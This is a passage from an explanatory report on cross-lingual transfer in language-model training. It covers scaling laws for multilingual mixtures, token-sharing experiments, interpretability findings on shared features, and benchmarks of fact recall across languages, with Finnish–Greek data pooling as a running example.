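English is among the five most helpful sources for 19 of 30 target languages, ahead of French (16), Spanish (13) and, more surprisingly, Hebrew (11). Related languages tend to help each other, for example Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, or Indonesian and Malay. Scores tend to be higher between languages that share a script or a family, and the link with script is stronger. Anyone choosing languages for a training mixture can look up the scores in Mozilla Data Collective's *ATLAS Cross-Lingual Transfer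 Matrix* (2026), which has a row for each target and a column for each source.

Harmsen and colleagues calculate that English, the best source language, has an average score of −0.005 across 24 languages, so adding English neither helped nor hurt a typical target with plenty of text. Hebrew ranks second, with an average of −0.074. The 24 languages do not include Spanish or German, which might have ranked higher.

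Harmsen and colleagues also asked whether English ranks first because of the language itself or because there is so much English text. They adjusted the scores for differences in script, ancestry and geography, and for resources, using the number of Wikipedia articles as a rough measure. English then lost first place to Marathi and Filipino. The top language varied when they repeated the analysis, so the result doesn't justify collecting Marathi in particular. But it suggests that English ranks high partly because there is so much of it, which would also explain why French and Spanish do well.

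The averages for script don't reliably predict the score for a particular pair. When Harmsen and colleagues predicted the scores from shared script alone, the correlation with the actual scores was 0.14. An overall measure of grammatical similarity did worse, at 0.04. A more flexible method that used 387 features of grammar and vocabulary reached 0.71 for languages it had not seen, but only about 0.41 when both languages in a pair were new. A country could use such a method to list promising partner languages before training anything, but it would still need to test them.

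Longpre and colleagues suspect that a shared script helps because languages written in the same letters can share tokens. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* offers some indirect support. Its models process text as images, so languages have no tokens to share, and adding languages in a familiar script harmed performance on the existing languages about as much as adding languages in new scripts.

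### When only one side gains

When two countries pool their data, a gain for one does not generally imply a gain for the other. Across the whole matrix, the correlation between the score from language A to language B and the score from B to A is −0.11, which Longpre and colleagues do not consider significant.

By contrast, pairs that share both family and script, such as French and Spanish or Russian and Ukrainian, mostly have similar scores in both directions. Pairs that share neither, such as Chinese and Farsi or Russian and Vietnamese, tend to have lower scores and larger differences between the two directions. Finnish and Greek share neither family nor script, so they belong to the group where similar scores in both directions are least likely.

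Most of the scores behind these comparisons are estimates, and errors in them could make transfer look less symmetric than it is. However, Cao and colleagues also find asymmetric transfer using a different method, Shapley values from cooperative game theory. A language's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding it to the training data lowers the loss in the target language, taken over all combinations of the other languages. For seven languages, this requires training 127 models, one for each possible combination.

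All the Shapley values that Cao and colleagues calculated were positive, which is compatible with the negative averages in ATLAS because the two measure different things. In the game, each language adds a fixed amount of its own text, and the Shapley value is an average that includes teams without the target language. Japanese text surely helps a model with Chinese if the model has no Chinese text. But for a country that already has text in its own language, only the teams that include that language are relevant, and a positive Shapley value does not show that a partner's text helps those teams.

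Transfer scores also depend on model size. In ATLAS, larger models had better scores for language pairs that helped each other, such as Spanish and Portuguese. They improved more for pairs that interfered, such as English and Chinese, whose scores moved closer to zero. Scores from models with 2 billion parameters are therefore likely to exaggerate the interference in larger models. Longer training has a smaller effect and, if anything, lowers the scores.

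### How much bigger a model for more languages must be

To measure the curse of multilinguality, Longpre and colleagues trained models on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages and fitted a second law:

L = L_∞ + A · K^φ/N^α + B · K^ψ/D_t^β

K is the number of languages, D_t is the number of tokens in the target language, and L_∞ corresponds to E in the first law. The exponent φ shows how the number of parameters needed changes as languages are added, and a positive value means that languages compete for space in the model. The exponent ψ shows how the amount of text needed in each language changes, and it is negative when each language needs less text of its own because training on the others helps.

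The fitted values are φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04, so both effects are small. If the model and the text per language stay the same, doubling the number of languages raises the second term by 8% and lowers the third by 3%. The loss then falls only if the third term, which comes from the shortage of text, is at least about three times the second, which comes from the shortage of parameters.

This helps explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Chang and colleagues' tiny models had too few parameters, while the larger models that Jeha and colleagues trained on scarce Arabic had too little text. Jeha and colleagues' 600-million-parameter model, trained on Arabic and English, had a lower loss in Arabic (2.87) than a 1.43-billion-parameter model trained only on Arabic (3.00).

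Suppose now that developers want to multiply the number of languages by r without raising the loss in any of them. There are many ways to do this, since a larger model can make up for less text and the other way round. The combination that needs the least training compute is

parameters × r^(φ/α)
text per language × r^(ψ/β)
total text × r^(1 + ψ/β)

Quadrupling the number of languages requires 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text. Each language then needs 2.74/4, or about 68%, of the text it needed before. Compute rises by a factor of 1.4 × 2.74, or 3.84. For twice as many languages, Longpre and colleagues give 1.18 times the parameters and 1.66 times the text, so each language needs 83% of the text it needed before.

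Pooling the languages saves text but little computation. Training one joint model on four languages takes 3.84 times the compute of training a model on one language, which is only 4% less than training four separate models. The joint model is also 40% larger than each separate model would be, so it takes more compute to run, even for someone who only needs one of the languages. But a country that has run out of text may gladly accept a larger model if it can then manage with a third less text in its own language.

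These figures are sensitive to ψ. If ψ were 0 instead of −0.04, with everything else unchanged, covering four times as many languages would take 5.6 times the compute, and training separate models would take much less.

The law also assumes that every language gets an equal share of the training and that repeated text is as useful as new text. The largest mixture, with 50 languages, gave Bambara, a language of Mali with very little text online, as many tokens as English. The model must therefore have trained on the same Bambara text many times. Most real mixtures have unequal shares, as did those in the experiments by Foroutan and colleagues, so the factors of 1.4 and 2.74 do not apply directly to such mixtures.

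In theory, languages need less room than these results imply. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents text needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. By the ATLAS formula, extrapolated well beyond the 50 languages it was fitted on, a hundred times as many languages would need about three times as many parameters. The proof shows that a compact arrangement exists, but ordinary training may not find it, and the paper reports that real models get worse as languages are added.

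### Adapting a multilingual model or starting afresh

A country can also continue pretraining a finished multilingual model on its own language, instead of using a joint model as it is or one trained only on its own text. Longpre and colleagues compared this with training a new single-language model of the same size.

The adapted model does better at first because it has already learned much of the language, but the new model later overtakes it. For models with 2 billion parameters, this took between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Below that range, adapting gave the lower loss for the same amount of further training. Longpre and colleagues don't explain why the new model eventually does better or why languages differ.

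Few languages have that much text. Cao and colleagues count 54 billion tokens of Finnish in FineWeb-2, a public collection of web pages. If Finnish behaves like the languages in the test, a new Finnish model would have to train on all of this text about three to five times before it beat an adapted one. The crossover comes later in larger models. The compute needed to reach it grows roughly as N^1.65, where N is the number of parameters, so the number of tokens grows roughly as N^0.65. A model with 8 billion parameters would need about 350 to 700 billion tokens, or between six and thirteen passes through the Finnish collection.

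The thresholds depend on the multilingual model a country starts from. The one tested was trained on 420 languages, with 5% of its training in English and about 1.4% in each of the other large languages, including Finnish and Greek. The paper says this training ran for 1 billion tokens in the main text but 1 trillion in the appendix. The larger figure is more plausible, because the researchers say they chose the length to reflect real practice. At that length, the model would already have been trained on about 14 billion tokens of Finnish. A better starting model would presumably raise the thresholds.

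This weakens the case for a new pool in one respect, because good multilingual models are free to download, and adapting one gives a country much of the benefit of other languages' data without any agreement to share data. A pool has to produce a better model than this adaptation does, not just a better one than training from scratch.

### Choosing the mixture

A scaling law can also help partners decide how much of the training to give each language, because they can search for the shares with the lowest predicted loss instead of training a model for every option.

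ShapleyLaw does this with a formula much like that of He and colleagues. In place of a family's share it has a weighted sum over all the languages,

Θ_j = Σ p_i · φ_ij

where p_i is the share of language i, and φ_ij, which Cao and colleagues derive from the Shapley values, measures how much it helps language j. (This φ has nothing to do with the one in ATLAS.) The weight is 1 for the most helpful language, normally j itself, and lower for the others.

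Cao and colleagues then tested several laws by training models on the mixtures that the laws predicted would give the lowest total loss across ten languages, including Finnish, Croatian and Malay. Each model had 243 million parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Source of the mixture | English | Finnish | Malay | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShapleyLaw | 26.0% | 5.3% | 1.5% | 24.11 |
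| Equal shares | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 24.44 |
| Shares flattened with an exponent of 0.5 | 13.2% | 4.7% | 2.4% | 24.68 |
| He and colleagues | 14.1% | 12.6% | 10.7% | 24.75 |
| ATLAS | 1.5% | 12.4% | 10.5% | 25.35 |
| Shares as on the web (CommonCrawl) | 61.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 25.49 |

The mixture based on ATLAS, which gave English almost nothing and Japanese 28%, did worse than giving every language the same share. A law can evidently predict the loss of most mixtures quite well and still lead to a bad choice, because a search for the lowest predicted loss favours mixtures whose loss the law underestimates. However, the comparison comes from the developers of a rival law, and it used a model much smaller than those behind the transfer matrix.

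ShapleyLaw's advantage over equal shares is 0.03 per language, or 1.4%. Partners could reasonably decide that equal shares are good enough and easier to agree on. To optimise the shares instead, they would have to agree on what to minimise. When Cao and colleagues gave less weight to languages that are intrinsically harder to predict, the recommended share for Finnish rose from 5.3% to 10.3%, while English fell from 26.0% to 18.1%.

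The best mixture can change completely with the goal. For average accuracy across English, German, French, Spanish and Croatian on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short descriptions, the mixture calculated with ShapleyLaw was 95.7% English, 4% Croatian and 0.1% each of the others. It scored 35.6%, compared with 34.3% for equal shares and 35.5% for a mixture with 90% English. These differences are small, and an average can rise even when accuracy falls in one language, so this evidence would not persuade a French or German partner to accept a 0.1% share.

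None of this covers a language whose text runs out during training. Cao and colleagues left out random mixtures in which any language had 1.5 billion tokens or fewer, because training became unstable. Sedova and colleagues fitted a law for this case, with one scarce source of text and one plentiful source. Like ATLAS, it discounts repeated text, and it predicts the best share for the scarce source. Using the share their law predicted, instead of the best share found by experiment, wasted a median of 26% of the training. The median was 88% for a law that counted repeated text as new. Even the better law was therefore not very reliable, and their models had at most 805 million parameters.

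The laws have had few tests on larger models. Cao and colleagues fitted theirs to models with up to 1.46 billion parameters, then predicted the loss of four models with 3.2 billion. The error ranged from 0.4% in English to 1.8% in Korean. They also found that transfer between languages followed almost the same pattern in models with 50 million and 243 million parameters, so the Shapley values, which take a lot of computation, may need calculating only once, on small models. The largest ATLAS model has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. The developers of those commercial models must have made similar measurements, but according to Longpre and colleagues, the only company report to discuss multilingual scaling laws was Meta's on Llama 3, which covered them briefly and described a model trained on just 8% non-English text.

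## Experiments on why one language helps another

Nobody has directly measured transfer between Finnish and Greek. Knowing why training on one language improves performance in another helps in judging such a pair. Researchers have proposed four main causes, which lead to different predictions for two languages with no visible similarities.

| Proposed cause | How it would work | Prediction for two languages with no shared tokens |
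|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary and script | Texts in both languages contain some of the same tokens, such as "2026" or "Nokia", so training on one language adjusts parameters that the other needs | No transfer |
| Similar grammar | The model reuses a rule learned in one language | Transfer if the grammars are alike |
| Shared representations of meaning | The model represents Finnish *pieni* and Greek *mikros* (both "small") in the same way internally | Transfer between any two languages, once the model has connected them |
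| Shared content | Texts in both languages describe the same things | Transfer where the subjects overlap |

In ATLAS, transfer is better between languages that share a script, and in Chang and colleagues' small models it is better between languages with similar syntax. But related languages often share script, grammar and subject matter, so these correlations can't show which of these similarities improve transfer. To find out, researchers have to remove one at a time.

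### A copy of English with new tokens

Schäfer and colleagues made an artificial copy of English that differs from the original only in its tokens, so it isolates the first cause. They chose at random which version to use for each passage, so no passage appeared in both. They did not tell the model which tokens stood for the same word.

The table compares the copy with real French, each trained together with English on 1.2 billion tokens in total. A token efficiency above 1 means English helped.

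| Second language | Its share of the text | Perplexity when trained alone on that share | Perplexity in the joint model | Token efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of English | 50% | 25.3 | 26.1 | 0.89 |
| Copy of English | 10% | 48.4 | 32.8 | 2.08 |
| French, no shared tokens | 50% | 18.4 | 19.4 | 0.82 |
| French, no shared tokens | 10% | 34.1 | 31.9 | 1.05 |
| French, shared tokens | 50% | 18.4 | 19.0 | 0.88 |
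| French, shared tokens | 10% | 34.1 | 29.0 | 1.27 |

With an even split, the model apparently learned English twice. Schäfer and colleagues measured the similarity between its representations of each token and the token's copy, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The average was 0.02 with an even split and 0.28 with a 90/10 split. They also compared gradients, the parameter changes that would improve the model on a given passage. The gradients for a passage and its copy had a similarity of 0.07 with an even split and 0.53 with a 90/10 split, so training on one version should have improved the other much more in the unequal mixture.

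Imbalance also helped the copy when the total amounts of original and copied English were equal, so having less text, and therefore more to learn, may not fully explain a language's gain. In a longer run of 3.6 billion tokens, Schäfer and colleagues used 90% original English in the first half and 90% copied English in the second. Perplexity was 21.5 on the original and 19.3 on the copy, compared with 22.2 on each when they mixed the two evenly throughout.

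Adding more versions of English also helped. With ten versions in equal shares, token efficiency was about 1.7, perhaps because a small model lacks the capacity to learn English ten separate times. When one version made up half the text, token efficiency for the other nine rose to about 3.6.

The results for French were much weaker. When French made up 10% of the data and shared no tokens with English, the model did only as well in French as if it had 5% more French data. Alternating the proportions gave worse results in both languages than an even mixture, and English and French representations were no more alike in unequal mixtures than in even ones. The gain for scarce French also disappeared with longer training, although it nearly doubled in a larger model. French may therefore have gained because it was scarce, and Schäfer and colleagues call the role of imbalance in real languages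 inconclusive.

Finland and Greece have similar amounts of text, so their pool would resemble the even split, which was the worst case for both the copy and French. But the main models had only 85 million parameters outside the vocabulary, and this limited capacity may explain some of the harm.

### Removing shared tokens from real languages

Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, used the same method on six real language pairs. They trained models of about the same size on English and one other language, fine-tuned them on English XNLI examples and tested them in the other language. In some models, the two languages shared every token that appeared in both. In others, they shared only those with similar meanings (such as "actor" in English and Spanish), only those with different meanings (such as "pie", Spanish for "foot"), or none.

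| Test language | All shared tokens | Similar meanings only | Different meanings only | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 42.7% |
| German | 69.4% | 70.0% | 69.3% | 35.0% |
| Turkish | 49.5% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 37.8% |
| Chinese | 63.3% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 36.4% |
| Arabic | 61.3% | 61.1% | 49.4% | 32.9% |
| Swahili | 48.2% | 49.3% | 43.5% | 33.8% |

Random guessing gives 33% accuracy, so transfer nearly vanished without shared tokens. English accuracy stayed between 74% and 80% throughout, so sharing tokens did not visibly harm it.

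The training text consisted of sentences and their translations, shuffled together, so the experiment also tests the effect of shared content. Shared content was not enough to produce transfer in these models when the languages shared no tokens. Even Chinese and Arabic shared some tokens with English, often English words that appear in Chinese or Arabic text. Finnish and Greek web pages must also share numbers, brand names and English words.

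Earlier experiments with encoders, which Kallini and colleagues review, found that shared tokens made little difference. The disagreement may come from the type of model or from other differences in design. If shared tokens matter as much as the new results suggest, Chang and colleagues may have underestimated the value of text in other languages, since they gave each target language a separate tokeniser.

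Grammar seems to need the same kind of bridge. In "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", the verb agrees with "dogs", although "donkey" is nearer. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) removed such sentences from English training text, so the remaining text didn't show whether verbs agree with the subject or with the nearest noun. Each model had first trained on another language, with or without sentences that settle the question. The table shows how many percentage points those earlier sentences added to accuracy on an English agreement test.

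| Earlier language | All shared tokens | 1,000 shared tokens | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +5.5 | +5.8 | +0.8 |
| German | +1.7 | +2.7 | +0.8 |
| Russian | +1.0 | +1.6 | +0.1 |
| Japanese | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

The row for English is another cloned-language experiment. Identical grammar helped very little without shared tokens, but 1,000 shared tokens restored the whole effect. The effects were small, and even the best models scored only about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. On a second test, made from natural sentences, only the English-to-English effect was reliable.

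Yamaguchi and colleagues also froze the model's inner layers while it learned the second language, so only its representations of individual tokens could adapt. Ordinary joint training may connect two grammars more easily than this setup does.

### Examples that repeat and examples that add

Shared tokens may help a model connect two languages, but they don't show what it gains from the foreign text. Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2023), in *How do languages influence each other?*, approached this by tracing a model's answers back to individual fine-tuning examples. They fine-tuned the smaller XLM-R on 2,000 examples in each of five languages. For each of 125 test items per task, they then estimated the influence of all 10,000 training examples:

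influence = Σ over training rounds of cos(gradient for the training example, gradient for the test item)

A high score means that training on the example moved the parameters in a direction that also helped with the test item. To check the scores, the researchers removed the 100 most helpful examples and retrained the model, which became less confident in its correct answers.

Many of the most influential examples were in other languages. For two of the tasks, the training set contained the same items in all five languages, so Choenni and colleagues could check whether an influential foreign example was a translation of an influential native one. They call such translations reinforcing and the other influential foreign examples complementary.

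On XNLI, 58% to 62% of the helpful foreign examples were reinforcing. On PAWS-X, where the task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, the share was 43% to 46% for the European languages and 31% for Korean. PAWS-X pairs often contain nearly the same words in a different order, such as two sentences that disagree about which of two rivers flows into the other. Choenni and colleagues suggest that XNLI depends mainly on content, which is the same in every translation, while PAWS-X also depends on grammar, which varies between languages.

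The distinction between reinforcing and complementary examples matters for pooling because a country can produce reinforcing examples itself by machine-translating its own data, while complementary examples give it a reason to want a partner's data.

But "complementary" has a narrow meaning here. Every foreign example had a translation in the native training data, even if that translation was not among the most influential examples. The PAWS-X result therefore shows that the model drew on different items in different languages, not that it gained content its native data lacked.

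The rankings also depended heavily on the mix of training languages. When Choenni and colleagues left Korean out of the PAWS-X training data, only 5% of the most helpful examples for Korean were translations of the Korean examples that had mattered when Korean was included. The most useful examples from another language may therefore be hard to identify in advance.

A third task, judging whether product reviews were positive or negative, came closer to real pooling because different customers wrote the reviews in each language. The model relied on examples in the test language about 10 percentage points more than it did in the translated tasks, but still drew heavily on examples in other languages. Because the reviews were not translations of each other, the researchers could not divide them into reinforcing and complementary examples. They also did not compare accuracy with and without the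 foreign reviews, so the model could have relied on them without needing them.

### Shared features inside large models

Interpretability researchers look for shared meaning directly in a model's internal activity. They break this activity down into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as smallness.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages and activated features for largeness. Other features tracked the language of the question and turned the result into "large", "grand" or "大".

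The researchers then changed the features to see whether the model was using them. They replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in each language, though they had to raise the new features to about six times their normal strength. When they replaced the features for smallness with ones for heat, the model gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language.

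Lindsey and colleagues also measured sharing on paragraphs translated between the three languages, dividing the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle, which fits a model that processes input and output in language-specific features but does much of the processing in between with shared ones. English still had a special role, because the shared features had stronger direct connections to English words.

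Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary check on whether the overlap could come from stray activity unrelated to meaning. The last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs shared more features than the first sentences, whereas the last sentences of unrelated paragraphs shared fewer than the first. This pattern is expected if the model builds up a representation of the paragraph's meaning as it processes the text.

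Small models show a similar pattern, and it does not depend on English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models with 178 million parameters on five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. Features were shared most widely across languages in the middle layers for every mixture, and also in a model trained only on French, German, Arabic and Chinese. Arabic still did worse, partly because the tokeniser split its words into small pieces, which the early layers had to put back together.

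Larger models seem to share more features between languages. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially clear for English and Chinese, which use different scripts. However, the comparison covers only two models, which may differ in more than size.

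*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimates how much individual pretraining passages affected a model's answers. The researchers found the ten most influential English passages for two English prompts, then translated the prompts into Korean and Turkish. The passages had almost no influence on answers to the translated prompts in a model with 810 million parameters, but their influence grew steadily across models with 6.4, 22 and 52 billion parameters. The evidence covers only two prompts, but the trend agrees with Jeha and colleagues' finding that English text helped Arabic more in larger models.

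### Does sharing cause the transfer?

Lindsey and colleagues' substitutions show that Claude uses shared features to answer questions, but they don't show that English text improved its French. A model trained on plenty of text in both languages could learn about smallness from each one separately and still end up with a single feature for both. To test whether English text helps, researchers have to change the amount of sharing and see whether transfer changes with it.

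In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) studied transfer between artificial languages for the board game Othello, each with its own tokens for the moves. They trained a classifier to work out the position on the board from a model's internal activity in one language, then applied it to another. For the simplest pair of languages, the classifier got 53% of the squares right when the languages shared no tokens and 97% when they shared the tokens for two moves. With those shared tokens, the model represented the board in much the same way in both languages, but fine-tuning it on a wider range of games in one language did not improve its play in the other. Transfer appeared only when they trained the model to give its moves in a single set of output tokens, whatever the input language.

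Results for real languages are mixed. Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, gave XLM-R extra training, mostly designed to bring its representations of two languages closer together. They then fine-tuned it on English tasks and tested it in nine other languages. When they fine-tuned the whole model, the extra training raised or lowered average accuracy by at most four percentage points. When they trained only the final classifier, the effect ranged from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 20, depending mainly on the task and the method used to align the languages.

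Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) ran the most direct test for pretraining in *Alignment without Transfer*. They trained 39 models with a billion parameters, each on either one language or English paired with German, French, Arabic or Chinese. Apart from the languages, only the tokeniser varied. Every tokeniser had 64,000 tokens, but some covered 419 languages and others only two, leaving far more tokens for each language.

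Better tokenisers increased sharing between languages. In the English–German models, the first layer where at least 90% of sentences most resembled their own translations moved from layer 13 to layer 10. Facts also became more closely linked across languages. Von Rad and colleagues switched off the 100 neurons most important for a fact in one language and measured the damage to the same fact in the other. They compared this with the damage from switching off the second language's own 100 neurons. For French, the first was 34% of the second with the 419-language tokeniser and 56% with the two-language one. For Arabic, the figure rose from 10% to 33%. They tested only facts that the model already knew in both languages, so their result does not conflict with Gaber and colleagues' finding that planted facts barely carried over.

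Transfer hardly changed with the choice of tokeniser. Adding English raised the loss on the partner language, compared with a single-language model trained on the same amount of that language, by an average of 0.2% with the 419-language tokeniser and about 0.7% with the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Adding a partner language raised the loss on English by 2.3% to 3.1%.

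More sharing is therefore not enough to produce more transfer, at least in models of this size. Sharing could still be necessary, since Kallini and colleagues' models without shared tokens had weaker links between the languages and almost no transfer.

With every tokeniser, French gained most from English, German was roughly unaffected, and Arabic and Chinese did worse. Poor tokenisers for Arabic and Chinese therefore can't explain why these pairs fare worse than pairs with a common script. The experiment had only two pairs of each kind, so it cannot separate the effect of script from other differences between the languages, and every pair included English. Still, the results give Finland and Greece little reason to expect a better joint tokeniser to turn a loss from pooling into a gain.

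## How far facts and local knowledge carry across languages

Text in a partner language contains facts as well as examples of the language. School maths is the same in Finnish and Greek, so a model can learn it from either. But the rules for a building permit in Thessaloniki appear almost only in Greek, so a model must use what it learned from Greek text to answer a question about them in Finnish.

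The facts that Gaber and colleagues planted barely carried over from one language to another, but their models were small. Outsiders can't plant facts in a leading commercial model's training text, so they have to test such a model by asking it questions.

### Right in German, wrong in Korean

A model that answers a question wrongly in Korean may have failed to transfer the fact from another language, or it may never have learned the fact in any language. To distinguish these cases, Goldman and colleagues tested every ECLeKTic question in the language of the original Wikipedia article and in eleven others.

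The sample for each language was 100 Wikipedia articles that had at least 100 views in 2023 and were missing from the other eleven Wikipedias. Google's Gemini wrote a question and answer from the first ten sentences of each article. Human annotators then removed questions about general knowledge, such as science, and added missing context. For example, a question in Hebrew about "Survivor" had to specify the Israeli version of the show. This left 384 questions, or 4,608 including translations into the other eleven languages.

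The benchmark has two scores:

overall success = questions right in both languages / all questions

transfer score = questions right in both languages / questions right in the source language

Gemini 2.0 Pro had an overall success of 41.6% and a transfer score of 65.0%. It therefore answered about 64% of the questions correctly in the source language, but got about a third of those wrong when they were asked in other languages. GPT-4o did about as well, with 38.8% and 67.0%.

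Goldman and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly strong hints. Its transfer score was 62.3% with no hint, 70.0% when they named the source language, 75.8% when they gave the article's title and 96.0% when they gave it the article's text. The model could evidently understand the questions and phrase the answers, so most of its failures were due to recall.

A model that is generally poor at recalling facts in Korean would also have a lower Korean score, even for facts that appear in Korean text. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) therefore measures recall of those facts separately.

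### Has the gap narrowed?

Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, tested twenty models on ECLeKTic, school maths and multiple-choice questions from academic subjects. They point out a flaw in the transfer score, which can be low even when a model does equally well in every language. A model with a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the language, would have a transfer score of only 50%, because half of its correct answers in the source language would be followed by a wrong one in the target language.

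To avoid this, they tested each question ten times in each language and fitted a line,

share right in target language = m · share right in source language

where a slope m of 100% means that nothing is lost between languages. The table gives results on ECLeKTic.

| Model | Right in target languages | Transfer score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 19.8% | 58.8% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.6% | 55.3% | 68.6% |
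| GPT-OSS-20B | 18.0% | 53.5% | 80.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.4% | 61.0% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.2% | 67.0% | 73.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.5% | 66.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5% | 78.0% | 84.6% |

The larger of the two GPT-OSS models recalls more facts in every language, which raises its transfer score by 7.5 points, but its slope is almost the same as the smaller model's.

The median slope on ECLeKTic was 65.2% for models with a knowledge cutoff before January 2025 and 75.0% for models with a cutoff of January 2025 or later. The median rose from 90.7% to 97.6% on maths and from 73.2% to 88.4% on the academic questions. Bajpai and colleagues describe the two skill tests as nearly solved and progress on facts as "stalled".

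Even the ten-point rise on facts may have little to do with newer training methods. The earlier models are all open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, while the later group includes commercial models from Google and Anthropic. Gains within a model family are smaller, at 2.9 points from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash and 4.8 from Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B, and the confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons. Newer models may also have trained on translations of articles that existed in only one language in 2023. The gap in facts has therefore narrowed only slightly, if at all.

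Letting a model reason before it answers has a larger effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slope of 60.4% without reasoning and 81.7% with it. About 95% of the reasoning was in English, whatever the language of the question. The reasoning was 15% longer when the question was not in the source language.

A difference in script still matters for recalling facts. Averaged over all models, the slope on ECLeKTic was 79.1% between languages with the same script and 61.7% between languages with different scripts. On maths, the figures were 89.6% and 89.1%. Finnish and Greek use different scripts, so they are likely to be one of the harder pairs for recall.

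### Separate stores or noisier answers

One explanation is that models store facts in a form tied to the language of the training text. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, describe a "crosslingual knowledge barrier". When they translated English multiple-choice questions, putting the question and each option into a language chosen at random from five, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 68.6%.

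Part of that fall came from the models' tendency to avoid an option in another language even when it was correct, which is unrelated to stored facts. When the only translated option was a wrong one, they did better than on the all-English version.

Chua and colleagues also fine-tuned models on English text about Harry Potter and about invented authors. The models answered questions about both best in English, but they had also done so before the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on text that mixed several languages narrowed the gap between English and other languages, even when the text was unrelated to the questions. Unrelated text can't have supplied the missing facts, so the models must already have had some of them but been unable to use them in other languages.

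That fits a second explanation, that answers are just less reliable outside the source language. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the founding year of Kreeda Bharti, which has an article only in the Hindi Wikipedia. A model with no access to the fact in Hebrew would guess almost any year, while one with weak access would give years scattered around the correct answer, 1992. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers fit the second pattern, averaging 1991.7, give or take 8.4 years, in one set of runs.

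To test this more widely, they collected ten answers per question in each language, converted them into numbers that represent their meaning and compared the averages. For about 90% of ECLeKTic questions, the averages were as close as those of correct answers in different languages. This measure may count different answers as matching, since the names of two German voice actors could also have similar numbers.

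If noise is the main problem, combining several attempts should help. Piratla and colleagues gave models each question with five translations, none in the source language's script. The share of questions that GPT-5 answered correctly in both languages rose from 50.9% to 54.8%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 23.7% to 35.7%. GPT-5's gain is modest, and the translations came from the benchmark, so an ordinary user would not have them.

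Names cause much of the gap. Leaving the names in a translated question in their original form removed 60% to 70% of it for two Gemini 2.0 models. But a model can answer correctly without having seen a name in the target language. Models correctly answered a question about Pavagadh, a place in a Hindu story, in almost every language tested, although the name appears on the web in only three of the languages examined.

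The two explanations may describe different degrees of the same weakness. Text in one language may make the right answer only slightly more likely in another. That is too little for a small model to produce the answer, as Gaber and colleagues found, but enough for a large model to produce it some of the time. The evidence for noise comes from large models and languages with plenty of text, and Piratla and colleagues warn that it may not extend to languages with little text.

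### American and Chinese planning questions

Most ECLeKTic questions have short answers such as a name or a year. Law and administration are harder, because a model has to apply the right country's rules. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*, compared 25 models on Chinese and American urban planning. On average, the eight US models scored 13.6 percentage points higher on the American questions than on the Chinese ones, while the seventeen Chinese models scored 1.7 points lower. Deng, Zhu and colleagues call training data the "primary causal mechanism".

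The average for the US-origin models hides a sharp split, which the individual scores reveal.

| US-origin model | Chinese questions | American questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.2% | 91.1% | +43.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 30.0% | 55.3% | +25.3 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B | 49.0% | 73.1% | +24.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.4% | 75.6% | +4.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.5% | 86.4% | +3.9 |
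| Gemma-2-9B | 72.5% | 75.8% | +3.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 61.0% | 64.0% | +3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 70.6% | 71.9% | +1.3 |

Three models account for most of the 13.6 points, and the other five average 3.1. Claude Haiku, an American model, scored highest of all 25 on the Chinese questions.

Gemini's result looks like a fault in the test. It scored 40.7% on the simplest Chinese questions, which ask for one correct option, while a Chinese model with half a billion parameters scored 65.4%. Yet Gemini scored 84.0% on Chinese true-or-false questions. A problem with the format of its answers would explain this pattern better than ignorance of China, though the published scores aren't enough to confirm this.

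The Chinese models are also less varied than their number suggests, since twelve of the seventeen belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Most of the 25 models are small, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge leaving out the most recent generation.

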